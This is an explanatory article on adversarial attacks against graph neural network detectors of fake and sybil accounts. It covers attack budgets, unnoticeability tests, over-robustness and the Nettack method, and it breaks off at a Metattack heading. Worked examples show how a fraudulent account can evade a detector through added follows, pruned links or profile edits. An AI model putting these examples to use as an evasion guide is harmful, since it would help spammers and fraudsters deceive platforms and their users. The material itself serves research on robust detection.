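# Adversarial attacks on graph data, and sybil accounts that mimic ordinary users

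## What does a graph-based detector compute, and what can an attacker change?

An adversarial attack on graph data is a small, deliberate change to a network of linked records that leads a machine-learning model to misclassify some of the records. The records might be accounts that follow one another, papers that cite one another, or customers and the payments between them. *Deep Graph Anomaly Detection* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2024) lists abusive users, financial fraud and spam among the things such models help to find, so abusers, fraudsters and spammers have a reason to tamper with the data. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) was the first study of such attacks on graphs whose nodes carry attributes. People who run fake accounts change the same data less formally, adding an edge to the graph every time one of their accounts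 follows somebody or likes a post.

### From accounts to matrices

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them. On a social platform, the accounts are the nodes, and an edge can record a follow, a like or a mention. Follows have a direction, since one account can follow another without being followed back, while friendships are mutual. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (Sun, Dou and colleagues, 2018) gives Twitter as an example of a directed graph and Facebook as an example of an undirected one. The simplest models treat every edge as undirected.

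A detector receives the graph as two matrices, or tables of numbers. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. The attribute matrix $X$ has a row for every node and a column for every recorded property, such as the account's age or whether its profile contains a certain word.

Take four accounts. A seller runs a, b and c, which are all friends with each other; d belongs to an ordinary user who has no friends on the platform yet. The only attribute is the share of an account's posts that advertise something. Then, with invented numbers,

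$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1&0\\1&0&1&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad X=\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0.7\\0.7\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The seller controls $X$ more fully than $A$. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025) argue in *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* that the operator of a fake account can put anything in its profile and posts, now with the help of generated pictures and text, but has little control over the account's position among real users, because the recipient of a friend request decides whether to accept it. This is the main argument for using the graph in detection. It is stronger for friendships than for follows, because anyone can follow a public account without the owner's consent.

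Most research on these attacks concerns node classification, in which a model is given the whole graph and the correct class of a few nodes and predicts the class of the rest. A common test dataset is Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers joined by 5,429 citation links. Each paper's class is one of seven topics, and its attributes record which of 1,433 words it contains. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained their model on the topics of 20 papers per class, about 5% of the total, and measured its accuracy on 1,000 others. During training, the model had access to the words and citations of those 1,000 papers but not their topics.

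Learning from a few labels suits fake-account detection because good labels are scarce. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan describe datasets whose creators labeled an account fake because it had later disappeared. But well-run fake accounts survive for years, and real people close their accounts too, so some of the labels used in this field are wrong.

### What one layer computes

A graph neural network (GNN) classifies a node from its own attributes and those of the nodes around it. The standard simple version is Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN). Each of its layers first gives every node an edge to itself, so that the node's own attributes count. It then replaces the node's attributes with a weighted average over the node and its neighbours, multiplies the result by a matrix of trainable weights, and applies a simple function that usually just sets negative numbers to zero:

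$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\!\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ is the input to the layer, one row per node, and the first input $H^{(0)}$ is simply $X$. The matrix $\tilde A = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with the self-edges added, $\tilde D$ holds each node's number of edges on its diagonal (self-edge included), $W^{(l)}$ contains the trainable weights, and $\sigma$ is the simple function. The two factors $\tilde D^{-1/2}$ do the weighting. If node $i$ has $\tilde d_i$ edges and its neighbour $j$ has $\tilde d_j$, the attributes of $j$ enter the average for $i$ with weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}$, so an account linked to half the platform contributes little to each of its contacts. (These weights need not add up to exactly one, so "average" is slightly loose.)

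*Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) splits a layer like this into where information moves and what information moves. The normalised adjacency matrix fixes where it moves, and what moves is the attributes times the weights. An attacker can change the first by adding or removing edges, and the second by editing profiles.

Kipf and Welling stacked two layers. Writing $\hat A$ for the normalised adjacency matrix, their whole model is

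$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\hat A\;\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\hat A X W^{(0)}\right)W^{(1)}\right),$$

where ReLU is the function that zeroes negative numbers and softmax turns each node's final scores into probabilities, one per class. Training adjusts $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ until the labelled nodes get a high probability for their correct class. With two layers, a prediction depends on nodes up to two steps away.

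In the example of the seller, a, b and c each have three edges, counting the self-edge, so every weight among them is 1/3. One round of averaging raises a's value from 0.2 to (0.2 + 0.7 + 0.7)/3, or about 0.53. A detector that flags every account above 0.5 would therefore flag a after averaging, but not before.

### Why averaging over neighbours helps

The detector in the example works because the seller's accounts are connected to each other. Sociologists call the tendency of similar people to form ties homophily. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) summarizes it as "Similarity breeds connection" and gives examples including marriage, friendship, work and advice. The usual measure for graphs is the homophily ratio, which *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) defines as the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class. *Trustworthy Neighborhoods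 Mining* (2025) reports a ratio of 0.81 for Cora.

In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Li, Han and Wu (2018) measured how much the averaging helps on such a graph. They trained the same network on Cora with and without the multiplication by $\hat A$, using 20 labels per class. The multiplication raised accuracy from 53% to 71% with one layer and from 56% to 80% with two. They explain that nodes of one class tend to sit in densely linked clusters, so averaging makes their attributes more similar and the nodes easier to classify. But too much averaging does harm. They proved that if it is repeated indefinitely, all nodes in a connected part of the graph end up with values that depend only on how many edges they have, which is one reason GCNs tend to be shallow.

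The GCN suits social networks less well than citation networks. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HW-GNN*, describe GNNs as the mainstream method for detecting social bots (accounts operated by software), but note that the GCN and its early relatives assume homophily, which many real social networks lack. Miao, Liu and Gao (2024), in *BSG4Bot*, found that in MGTAB, a collection of Twitter accounts labelled as bot or human, an average of 65% of an account's neighbours shared its label. For accounts that shared a label with fewer than half of their neighbours, a plain neural network that ignored the graph outperformed the GCN.

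Mixed neighbourhoods seem to reduce a GCN's overall accuracy only modestly. On TwiBot-20, another Twitter dataset, *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) gives an accuracy of 83.5% for a GCN and 86.5% for H2GCN, a model built for such neighbourhoods. But an average over all accounts is weak evidence of accuracy on bots that link mostly to humans, which a careful operator would presumably try to create.

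### Detection without labels

A classifier can learn only the kinds of abuse that someone has already labelled. Anomaly detection instead looks for whatever is unusual. Qiao and colleagues define it as learning a function that gives every abnormal node a higher score than every normal one. The output is a ranking, and *Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection via Multi-Hypersphere Heterophilic Graph Learning* (2025) treats the top-ranked nodes as anomalies.

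When labels for both normal and abnormal nodes exist, anomaly detection becomes classification with classes of very unequal size, as *AnomalyGFM* (2025) explains. Without labels, the model learns the normal patterns in the graph and scores each node by its distance from them. This approach can in principle catch a scheme that nobody has seen before, but it measures how unusual an account is, and many unusual accounts belong to honest people.

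Whether behaviour is abnormal also depends on where in the graph it occurs. Qiao and colleagues add that the GCN layer's averaging makes linked nodes resemble each other, so a rare abnormal node among normal ones can blend in. The averaging that helped to expose the seller's account can therefore help to hide an anomaly. Operators can encourage this through camouflage, by adding ordinary-looking links or attributes.

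### Where the word "sybil" comes from

The term "Sybil attack" is older than graph neural networks and comes from work on peer-to-peer systems, which keep copies of a file on several computers so that no single machine can destroy it. In 2002 Douceur observed in *The Sybil Attack* that this protection fails if the computers are really one machine under several names. He called forging multiple identities a Sybil attack and credited the term to a colleague, Brian Zill. Sybil is the pseudonym of a patient diagnosed with multiple personalities in Flora Rheta Schreiber's 1973 book *Sybil*.

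Douceur showed that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, forging them is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. Even if every newcomer must solve a hard puzzle at the same moment, so that each identity requires computing power, a machine with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still present $\rho$ identities.

On social platforms, a sybil account is one of several accounts that a single actor runs while presenting them as different people. It need not be a bot, since one person can run twenty sybil accounts by hand. An automated weather feed that nobody mistakes for a human is a bot but not a sybil account. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan found that the literature loosely uses "bot", "sybil", "fraudulent" and "counterfeit" for fake accounts in general, so two studies of "bots" may cover different kinds of account.

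### The kinds of attack

The four questions in the table below follow *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020). *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) still divides attacks by whether they alter the graph or the attributes, and then by timing. In every kind of attack, a budget $\Delta$ limits how much the attacker may change.

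| Question | Kind of attack | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| What changes? | Edges | The attacker adds or removes links between existing nodes |
| | Attributes | The attacker edits recorded properties and leaves the links alone |
| | New nodes (graph injection) | The attacker creates nodes and links them to existing ones |
| When? | Evasion | The model has finished training and stays fixed |
| | Poisoning | The model trains on the changed data |
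| With what knowledge? | White-box | The attacker has the model's parameters, the data and the labels |
| | Grey-box | The attacker has the training data and labels but not the parameters |
| | Black-box | The attacker has neither parameters nor labels, but may be able to query the model |
| With what aim? | Targeted | Wrong answers for one or a few chosen nodes |
| | Untargeted | Lower accuracy overall |

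Researchers disagree about which of these settings deserve attention. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, call full white-box knowledge "often unrealistic", whereas Jin and colleagues defend it as a way to measure the worst case. White-box attacks are a hard test for a detector, but a successful one is little evidence of what a spammer could do from outside. Ngo and colleagues use the grey-box setting, in which the attacker trains a surrogate model as a stand-in for the real one and attacks that. Even this assumes more knowledge than an attacker is likely to have, because a platform has little reason to publish the list of accounts it has labelled as fake.

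Zügner and colleagues argued that evasion is the less realistic assumption for node classification, because the nodes to be classified are part of the graph during training. If an attacker alters the graph, the model will train on the altered version. This is true for Cora. But if a platform trains a detector in March and applies it to accounts that register in April, an attack remains an evasion attack until the next retraining.

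### Why a graph is not like an image

Much of the early work on adversarial attacks dealt with images, where an attacker can change thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see. Attackers usually choose these changes using the gradient, which measures how the model's output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. In a graph, two accounts either have a link or do not, so an attacker can only add or remove a whole edge. The gradient can still help identify which edges matter, but it may be misleading because it measures the effect of infinitesimal changes. Testing every combination of changes is also impractical. Cora's 2,708 papers form about 3.7 million pairs, any of which the attacker could link or unlink, and there are nearly 7 trillion ways to choose just two of those pairs.

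The other difference is that nodes depend on one another. An attacker must alter an image to make a trained classifier misjudge it, but altering one node in a graph can change the model's answer for another. Zügner and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who hijacks some accounts and manipulates them so that the model misjudges an account outside the fraudster's control. They call this an influencer attack, as opposed to a direct attack on the target.

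Both kinds of change work in the four-account example. Suppose a becomes friends with d, the ordinary user. Account a now has four edges, counting the self-edge, and its value falls to $0.2/4 + 2\times 0.7/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.45. This is under the threshold of 0.5, so the detector clears a. Alternatively, the seller can keep all the links the same and have b advertise less, which lowers b's attribute from 0.7 to 0.5. The average over the three friends is then about 0.47, and the detector clears all of them, including a and c, whose attributes did not change.

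Before they ran their experiments, Zügner and colleagues thought that this dependence could make predictions either more or less robust. A prediction based on many nodes might be steadier than one based on a single node, or a single manipulation might affect many predictions. Ngo and colleagues found that nodes with many edges are typically harder to attack. The averaging would suggest this, since one new link among three changes the result far more than one among three hundred. A single edge can therefore most easily change the classification of nodes like a newly created fake account, which has hardly any links.

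## How is an attack under a budget defined, and when does a change go unnoticed?

A definition of an attack specifies what the attacker wants, which parts of the graph the attacker can change, and by how much. Zügner and colleagues gave a definition in 2018 that much later work adapts. They also required the changes to be unnoticeable, which has proved much harder to define.

### Targets, attacker nodes and the budget

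The attacker wants the model to give the wrong class to a target node $v_0$, and controls a set of attacker nodes $\mathcal A$. An attribute can change only if it belongs to an attacker node, and an edge can change only if an attacker node is at one of its ends. The target may itself be an attacker node, as when a spammer disguises the very account that the detector is examining. If $A'$ and $X'$ are the changed versions of the adjacency matrix $A$ and the attribute matrix $X$, the budget condition is

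$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i}\left|X_{ui}-X'_{ui}\right|+\sum_{u<v}\left|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}\right|\le\Delta .$$

Here, each attribute is 1 if a given word occurs in the profile and 0 if it does not, so the first sum is the number of changed attributes. The second sum is the number of changed edges.

The attacker is allowed to change an edge while controlling only one of its ends. This matches how follows work, but it is generous to the attacker where edges are friendships, because the other user must accept a friend request.

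Among all the graphs that meet these conditions, the attacker looks for the one that maximises

$$\max_{c\ne c_{\text{old}}}\ln Z^*_{v_0,c}-\ln Z^*_{v_0,c_{\text{old}}},\qquad Z^*=f_{\theta^*}(A',X'),\qquad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta L(\theta;A',X').$$

Here $c_{\text{old}}$ is the target's original class, $Z^*_{v_0,c}$ is the probability that the model $f$ gives to class $c$ for the target, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $L$ is the training loss, which is low when the labelled nodes get a high probability for their correct class. The quantity is the log of the ratio between the probability of the most likely other class and that of the original class. If the model gives the original class 0.7 and the other class 0.2, it equals $\ln(0.2/0.7)$, or about −1.25. The attack succeeds when the quantity rises above zero, because the other class is then more probable than the original.

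The weights $\theta^*$ depend on $A'$ and $X'$ because the definition assumes poisoning. To evaluate candidate changes exactly, the attacker would have to retrain the model for each one. In an evasion attack, the weights are instead $\arg\min_\theta L(\theta;A,X)$, which the attacker can compute once from the original graph. An attack that works on this fixed model may fail after the model is retrained, because the weights change.

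Sun and colleagues put this into a more general form, which also covers attacks on single links and on whole graphs:

$$\max_{\hat G}\sum_i \mathcal L\big(f_{\theta^*}(c_i,\hat G),y_i\big),\qquad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\sum_j\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(c_j,G'),y_j\big),\qquad Q(\hat G,G)<\epsilon .$$

The $c_i$ are the targets, the $y_i$ are their correct labels, $G$ is the original graph and $\hat G$ is the changed one. Setting $G'=\hat G$ gives poisoning, and setting $G'=G$ gives evasion. The budget keeps a distance $Q$ between the two graphs below $\epsilon$, instead of limiting the number of changes. *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graph* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) and *Attacking and Securing Community Detection* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) use the same form. In the 2025 paper, the attacker wants software that divides a payment network into communities to put two members of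 a money-laundering ring in different ones.

The general form specifies very little until someone chooses $Q$. For their own attack, Niu and colleagues went back to counting changed edges, and added the restriction that a target can only alter edges within a few steps of itself. Sun and colleagues found no clear discussion in the literature of how to set the attacker's costs.

### What counts as one change?

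The choice matters even in a tiny example with invented numbers. Suppose a detector averages the suspicion scores of an account and the accounts it follows, and flags the account if the average is 0.5 or more. The detector stays fixed, so this is evasion. The account scores 0.9 and follows two others that score 0.8 and 0.7. The average is 0.8, so the detector flags the account.

The operator can start following respectable accounts that score 0.1. One such follow lowers the average to 0.625, a second to 0.52 and a third to 0.45, so three follows evade the detector. Alternatively, the operator can rewrite the account's own profile until it too scores 0.1. That alone lowers the average to 0.533, which is still too high, but one follow then lowers it to 0.425, so two changes are enough.

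Rewriting a profile and adding one follow uses less of the budget than adding three follows only if the rewrite counts as one change. The 2018 budget counts every altered word separately, so a new profile that differs from the old one in eight words uses eight units, while three follows use only three. If a rewrite counts as much as $r$ follows, it is the better choice only when $r+1<3$, that is, when $r<2$.

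*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) assigns separate weights to adding an edge, deleting an edge, adding an attribute and deleting an attribute. The budget limits the total weight of the changes, and an infinite weight rules a change out. If an operator cannot make genuine users follow back, those edges would have infinite weight. Realistic weights would also have to reflect the money that operators pay for accounts.

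### Total, per-node and degree-relative budgets

Many attacks on a whole network have only a total budget, usually a small percentage of all edges. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, argue that this allows far too much. On Cora-ML, a citation network of about 2,800 papers, they put a 5% budget at 798 changes, while the average paper has 5.68 edges and most have fewer than three. The 798 seems to count each edge once in each direction, since Zügner and colleagues give the network 7,981 edges, 5% of which is about 400. Either budget lets the attacker replace the entire neighbourhood of many nodes. Even at moderate total budgets, most of the nodes whose classification the attack flipped had more changed edges than they originally had edges.

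To fix this, they also limit the changes to each node to half its degree (its number of edges), rounded down. With changes amounting to 25% of the targeted nodes' edges, an attack limited only by a total budget cut a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML from 82.5% to 38.0%. With the per-node limit added, accuracy fell to 48.5%, so a good part of the damage came from rewiring individual nodes heavily. But because the limit is rounded down, a node with a single edge gets a budget of zero and cannot be attacked under this definition. Newly created fake accounts often have only one edge.

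Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, also combine a total limit with per-node limits. The limit for node $v$ grows with its degree $d_v$, as $\max(d_v-11+s,\,0)$, where $s$ is the strength of the attack, because nodes with many edges tend to be more robust and a fixed limit would test them only weakly. At $s=10$, the rule allows one change fewer than the node has edges. They also divide the edges into fixed ones, which nobody can alter, and fragile ones, which the attacker can add or remove. This suits social platforms, where a sybil operator's own follows are fragile and genuine users' follows are mostly fixed.

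The type of budget also affects how hard it is to compute the worst possible attack. For models that spread information by PageRank, a method that follows random walks through the graph, Bojchevski and Günnemann could compute this attack exactly when only per-node limits applied. Adding a total limit shared by all nodes makes the problem NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method is known, so they computed a bound instead. Attribute budgets can also have both kinds of limit. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) limits the number of changed attributes per node and over the whole graph.

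Zügner and colleagues limited their attack to a number of changes equal to the target's degree plus two. The table applies each rule to the account in the example, which follows two others and needs three new follows to evade detection. The last column is for a larger account that also scores 0.9, follows 40 accounts scoring 0.8 each, and needs 32 new follows.

| Budget | Account with 2 follows (needs 3) | Account with 40 follows (needs 32) |
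|---|---|---|
| 5% of all edges, in a network with 5,429 edges | 271 changes: evades | 271 changes: evades |
| Degree plus two | 4 changes: evades | 42 changes: evades |
| Degree minus one | 1 change: caught | 39 changes: evades |
| Half the degree | 1 change: caught | 20 changes: caught |

Every row uses the same detector. Saying that a model "withstands attack" therefore means little without giving the budget, and results under different budgets are hard to compare.

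### Two tests for unnoticeable change

A budget limits the number of changes but not how strange they look. People can compare an altered picture with the original by eye, but they can't do this with a large graph, so Zügner and colleagues tried to keep changes unnoticed by preserving some of the graph's statistical properties.

One of their tests concerns degrees. In many real networks the share of nodes with $x$ edges falls off roughly as a power law, $x^{-\alpha}$. The test estimates $\alpha$ for the original graph, for the changed graph and for both lists of degrees pooled together. It then asks whether two separate power laws describe the data better than one shared law does:

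$$\Lambda=2\left[\ell(\mathcal D_{G})+\ell(\mathcal D_{G'})-\ell(\mathcal D_{\text{pooled}})\right].$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is a list of degrees and $\ell$ is its log-likelihood under the fitted law, which is higher when the law matches the list better. The attacker may make a change only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004.

The threshold of 0.004 is probably a good deal more lenient than it looks. A statistician would normally conclude that two samples differ only when $\Lambda$ exceeds 3.84, which happens by chance 5% of the time, whereas two independent samples from the same power law would exceed 0.004 in 95% of cases. Zügner and colleagues chose the low threshold because somebody looking for tampering would worry more about missing it than about false alarms. But the two lists of edge counts are not independent samples, because they agree for every node whose number of edges the attacker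 left alone. A graph compared with itself scores exactly zero, and a few changed edges among thousands barely change the score.

The other test concerns attributes. Imagine a second graph whose nodes are words, with an edge between any two words that occur together in at least one record. A random walker starts at one of the words that a node already has, chosen at random, and takes one step. If $S_u$ is the set of words that node $u$ has, $d_j$ is the number of words that occur with word $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ occur together, the walker reaches a new word $i$ with probability

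$$p(i\mid S_u)=\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j}.$$

The attacker may add the word only if this probability is more than half of its maximum, which is reached by a word that occurs with everything in $S_u$. The attacker may always delete a word, since this creates no new combination.

If a profile has two words, "orchid", which occurs with 4 other words, and "today", which occurs with 100, the highest possible probability is (1/4 + 1/100)/2 = 0.13, and the threshold is half that, 0.065. A new word that has occurred only with "orchid" scores 0.125 and passes, while one that has occurred only with "today" scores 0.005 and fails, because occurring with such a common word is no sign that the new word belongs in the profile.

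The attribute test made the changes look more natural, but neither test stopped the attack from succeeding. Without the attribute test, Nettack, the search method in the 2018 paper, added words such as "david" to papers on neural networks, a class in which that word had never occurred. With it, Nettack added words like "probabilistic" and "bayesian".

### How much the tests miss

Later researchers added similar tests. Some compare how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other. One, devised for attacks that create new nodes, compares each node's attributes with those of its neighbours. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, checked four of these tests, including the likelihood-ratio test on degrees, against an attacker who knows which one the defender uses. The attacker generates four times as many harmful edges as the budget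 allows, then picks the ones that disturb that test least.

On Cora, this cut the test scores by between 64% and 100% and reduced the attack's effect on accuracy by at most two percentage points. Scores stayed close to zero until the attacker had added edges equal to between 5% and 12% of the graph's original number, and no test reached statistical significance when the added edges were below 10%. In a network of Cora's size, 10% is more than 500 false links.

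Jo and colleagues propose a measure called HideNSeek in place of fixed rules. A model trained only on the attacked graph learns which pairs of nodes seem to belong together and scores every edge. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen false edge looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen original one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect detection. Across five attack methods on Cora it ranged from 0.87 to 0.94, and in most of their tests it was clearly above 0.5 when only 2% of edges were false. On a network of Wikipedia pages where most links join different classes, a simple model that used only degrees did better than the learned one against one of the attacks (0.94 to 0.88).

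Most of these measures also need the original graph for comparison, but a platform has no certified clean copy of its own network. Its graph changes daily even without an attack. Sun and colleagues suggest basing the limit for such networks on how much they normally change over time, which seems more realistic than comparing two snapshots.

### Does the true label survive?

When an altered photograph of a cat changes a model's answer, the correct answer is still "cat". Research on graph attacks mostly assumed, without checking, that the correct answer also stays the same when a graph is altered. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*.

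They first show that preserving degrees does not preserve the meaning of a graph. Suppose two fake accounts are friends with each other, and so are two genuine users. An attacker can delete both friendships and make each fake account friends with a different genuine user. All four still have the same number of friends, so the degree test returns exactly zero, but two links within a class have become two links between classes. Repeating this swap across the network turns a graph with strong homophily into one where most links join accounts of different classes.

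To measure how often the correct answer changes, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues generated graphs for which the best possible classifier is known. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes share an edge with probability 0.63% if they are in the same class and 0.15% if they are in different classes, which match Cora's numbers of edges within and between classes. Each node also has 21 numerical attributes, and a parameter $K$ sets how far apart the two classes are on them. Because they knew the rules that generated the graph, they could calculate which class is more likely for any node, before and after an attack.

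A rough calculation shows how a few edges can change a node's most likely class. Links within a class are about 4.2 times as likely as links between classes, so each neighbour multiplies the odds in favour of its own class by 4.2. Ignoring its attributes, a node with three neighbours in class A and one in class B has odds of about 18 to 1 for A. Two new links to B make the odds even, and a third makes them 4.2 to 1 for B, so a classifier that still predicts A will be wrong more often than not.

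The table shows the share of nodes whose most likely class changed after the attacker linked them to nodes of the other class. The percentages in the headings are the best classifier's accuracy using attributes alone.

| Links added | $K=1$ (68%) | $K=3$ (93%) | $K=5$ (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
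| As many as the node's degree | 55.4% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Degree plus two | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

The last row is the budget from the 2018 experiments. It lets the attacker change the correct answer for practically every node when attributes are weak, but rarely when attributes nearly determine the answer. Cora's attributes are probably not that informative, since Li and colleagues found that using its citation links raises accuracy considerably.

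These figures show that the budget allows graphs in which the correct answer has changed. They do not invalidate the published attacks, since an attack may well succeed before reaching such a graph. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues call a change "adversarial" only if the model was right at first and then switches its answer, while the best classifier's answer stays the same. They found many such changes within the same budgets.

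The true class in these simulations also differs from the label of a fake account. The most likely class given the graph changes in the simulation, while the class that the program originally assigned to the node stays the same. Similarly, a spam account is still a spam account however many gardeners it follows. But if its links and profile have become those of a typical gardener, no detector that uses only that information can be expected to catch it, even if the model is made more robust. The platform needs other data, such as payment details or login records.

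### Over-robustness

A model can also fail by keeping its old answer after the correct one has changed, which Gosch, Sturm and colleagues call over-robustness. Conventional tests count every unchanged prediction as a success, even when the correct answer has changed, so a neural network that ignores edges would get a perfect score against any attack on edges.

To measure over-robustness, they counted how many changes a model withstands relative to a node's degree, then subtracted those it withstands while the best classifier still agrees with it. For a GCN at $K=0.5$, with a budget equal to the node's degree, over-robustness made up 30.3% of the measured robustness under a weak attack, which links the target to the nodes of the other class whose attributes are most similar to its own. Under the much stronger Nettack, it made up 11.4%. They also found that correcting for over-robustness doesn't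 change how models rank under strong attacks, but can change how they rank under weak ones. This is some reassurance about published comparisons that used strong attacks.

On a social platform, over-robustness would matter most when someone hijacks an ordinary user's account and uses it for fraud. The correct label has then changed, but an over-robust detector keeps classifying the account as legitimate because of its past. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues combined the GCN with label propagation, which spreads known labels along the edges, and reduced over-robustness at $K=0.5$ from 30.3% to 20.9% with no loss of accuracy. They also proved that, for a node newly added to the graph, the most accurate classifier is neither over-robust nor vulnerable to adversarial changes, so a designer does not in principle have to trade accuracy for robustness.

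It is uncertain how far this holds for real networks. Jo and colleagues object that the analysis depends on synthetic graphs with a known best classifier, and that it is hard to extend to real ones. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues had only indirect evidence for real graphs. In the Cora-ML citation graph, the typical paper with a single citation link kept its predicted topic after gaining more than ten links to papers on one other topic. They suspect over-robustness but could not confirm it without a best classifier for comparison, and the words in a paper might justify the model's confidence.

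Two later proposals avoid the need for a best classifier. The half-degree limit of Gosch, Geisler and colleagues rules out the large changes that most often alter the correct answer. It is a rule of thumb, though, and the table above suggests that even two or three links can be too many for some nodes. *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses tasks such as counting the closed loops of four nodes in a graph, where a program can recompute the correct answer after every change. This makes the label certain, but it works only when the graph alone determines the answer, and the graph does not determine who controls an account.

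## How does an attacker find the most damaging edges?

A budget still leaves the attacker an enormous number of graphs to choose from. Cora-ML has 2,810 papers and therefore 2,810 × 2,809 / 2 = 3,946,645 pairs that the attacker could link or unlink. The number of ways to choose five pairs is

$$\binom{3{,}946{,}645}{5}\approx 8\times 10^{30}.$$

A computer that tested a billion of these graphs every second would need about 250 trillion years. If the attacker changes only the links of one target paper, there are about 1.5 quadrillion possible sets of five changes. The same computer could test those in 17 days if the model stayed fixed. But in a poisoning attack, each test requires retraining the model, and at one second per retraining the search would take 46 million years. Practical attacks therefore approximate the search by replacing the model with a simpler one, choosing edges one at a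 time, or using gradients to guess which edges matter.

### Nettack: scoring one edge at a time

Zügner and colleagues attack a surrogate model: the two-layer GCN without the ReLU function between the layers. The two weight matrices then multiply into a single matrix $W$, and the class scores of all nodes are simply

$$\hat A^2XW.$$

The attacker can also drop the softmax, because the attack compares two classes of the same node and softmax shifts both log-probabilities equally. They train $W$ on the original graph and then keep it fixed. Each row of $XW$ holds one node's class scores based on its own attributes, and the target's final scores are a sum of these rows, weighted by the target's row of $\hat A^2$. A changed edge can affect only these weights.

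Nettack then repeats three steps until it has spent the budget $\Delta$:

1. List every change that the budget and the tests for unnoticeable change allow.
2. For each one, compute the target's score for the best other class minus its score for the original class.
3. Make the change that gives the largest result.

Suppose a fake account t is friends with two other fakes, p and q, which are also friends with each other. Three genuine users, u, v and w, are all friends with each other. An account's score is its value for "genuine" minus its value for "fake", and in $XW$ this is +1 for each genuine user and −1 for each fake. Account t starts with a score of −1, and the surrogate labels it genuine once its score is above zero. The operator controls only t, and everyone accepts t's friend requests.

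| Round | Score after the best new link | Score after the best deletion | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.55 | −0.92 | Link t to u |
| 2 | −0.28 | −0.33 | Link t to v |
| 3 | −0.10 | −0.04 | Delete the link to p |
| 4 | +0.14 | +0.37 | Delete the link to q |

Deleting a link achieves almost nothing in the first round, because t's remaining friend is also fake. It becomes the best move once t has genuine friends, so Nettack has to score all the options again after each change. Choosing one edge at a time can also miss better combinations. Linking t to u and deleting t's links to both fake friends would have produced a score of +0.09 after only three changes, but Nettack doesn't find this combination because a deletion is not the best move in round two.

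Rescoring is cheap. Each entry of $\hat A^2$ is

$$[\hat A^2]_{uv}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u\tilde d_v}}\sum_k\frac{\tilde a_{uk}\,\tilde a_{kv}}{\tilde d_k},$$

where $\tilde a$ is an entry of $\tilde A$ and $\tilde d$ counts a node's edges as before. Changing the edge between nodes $m$ and $n$ alters $\tilde d$ for those two nodes only, so Nettack can correct a handful of terms instead of multiplying the matrices again. The time per entry is constant, however large the graph is. The total running time grows in proportion to the budget and to the number of attacker nodes.

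In the 2018 experiments, the attacker had the whole graph and the training labels but not the real model, which trained on the graph after the attack. Each run had 40 targets that the surrogate initially classified correctly. Nettack's budget for each target was the target's degree plus two, and it could use part of that to change words. On Cora-ML, the share of targets that a GCN classified correctly fell from 0.90 to 0.01. Linking the target to random papers from other classes instead lowered the share to 0.61. An indirect attack, which could alter only five of the target's neighbours, lowered it to 0.67.

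The changes also worked against DeepWalk, which, unlike the GCN, learns from random walks and ignores attributes. The share of targets it classified correctly fell from 0.82 to 0.02. A direct attack still did significant damage when Nettack had data on only the tenth of the graph nearest the target, but an indirect attack needed about three quarters of the graph.

Zügner and colleagues also tried choosing edges by their gradient. They found that the gradient was often a poor approximation of the real effect of flipping an edge, and sometimes had the wrong sign. This hardly mattered on Cora-ML, where the gradient attack still reduced the share of targets classified correctly to 0.03. But on a network of political blogs, the share was 0.41 under the gradient attack, compared with 0.06 under Nettack.

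### Metattack: a gradient through the whole of training

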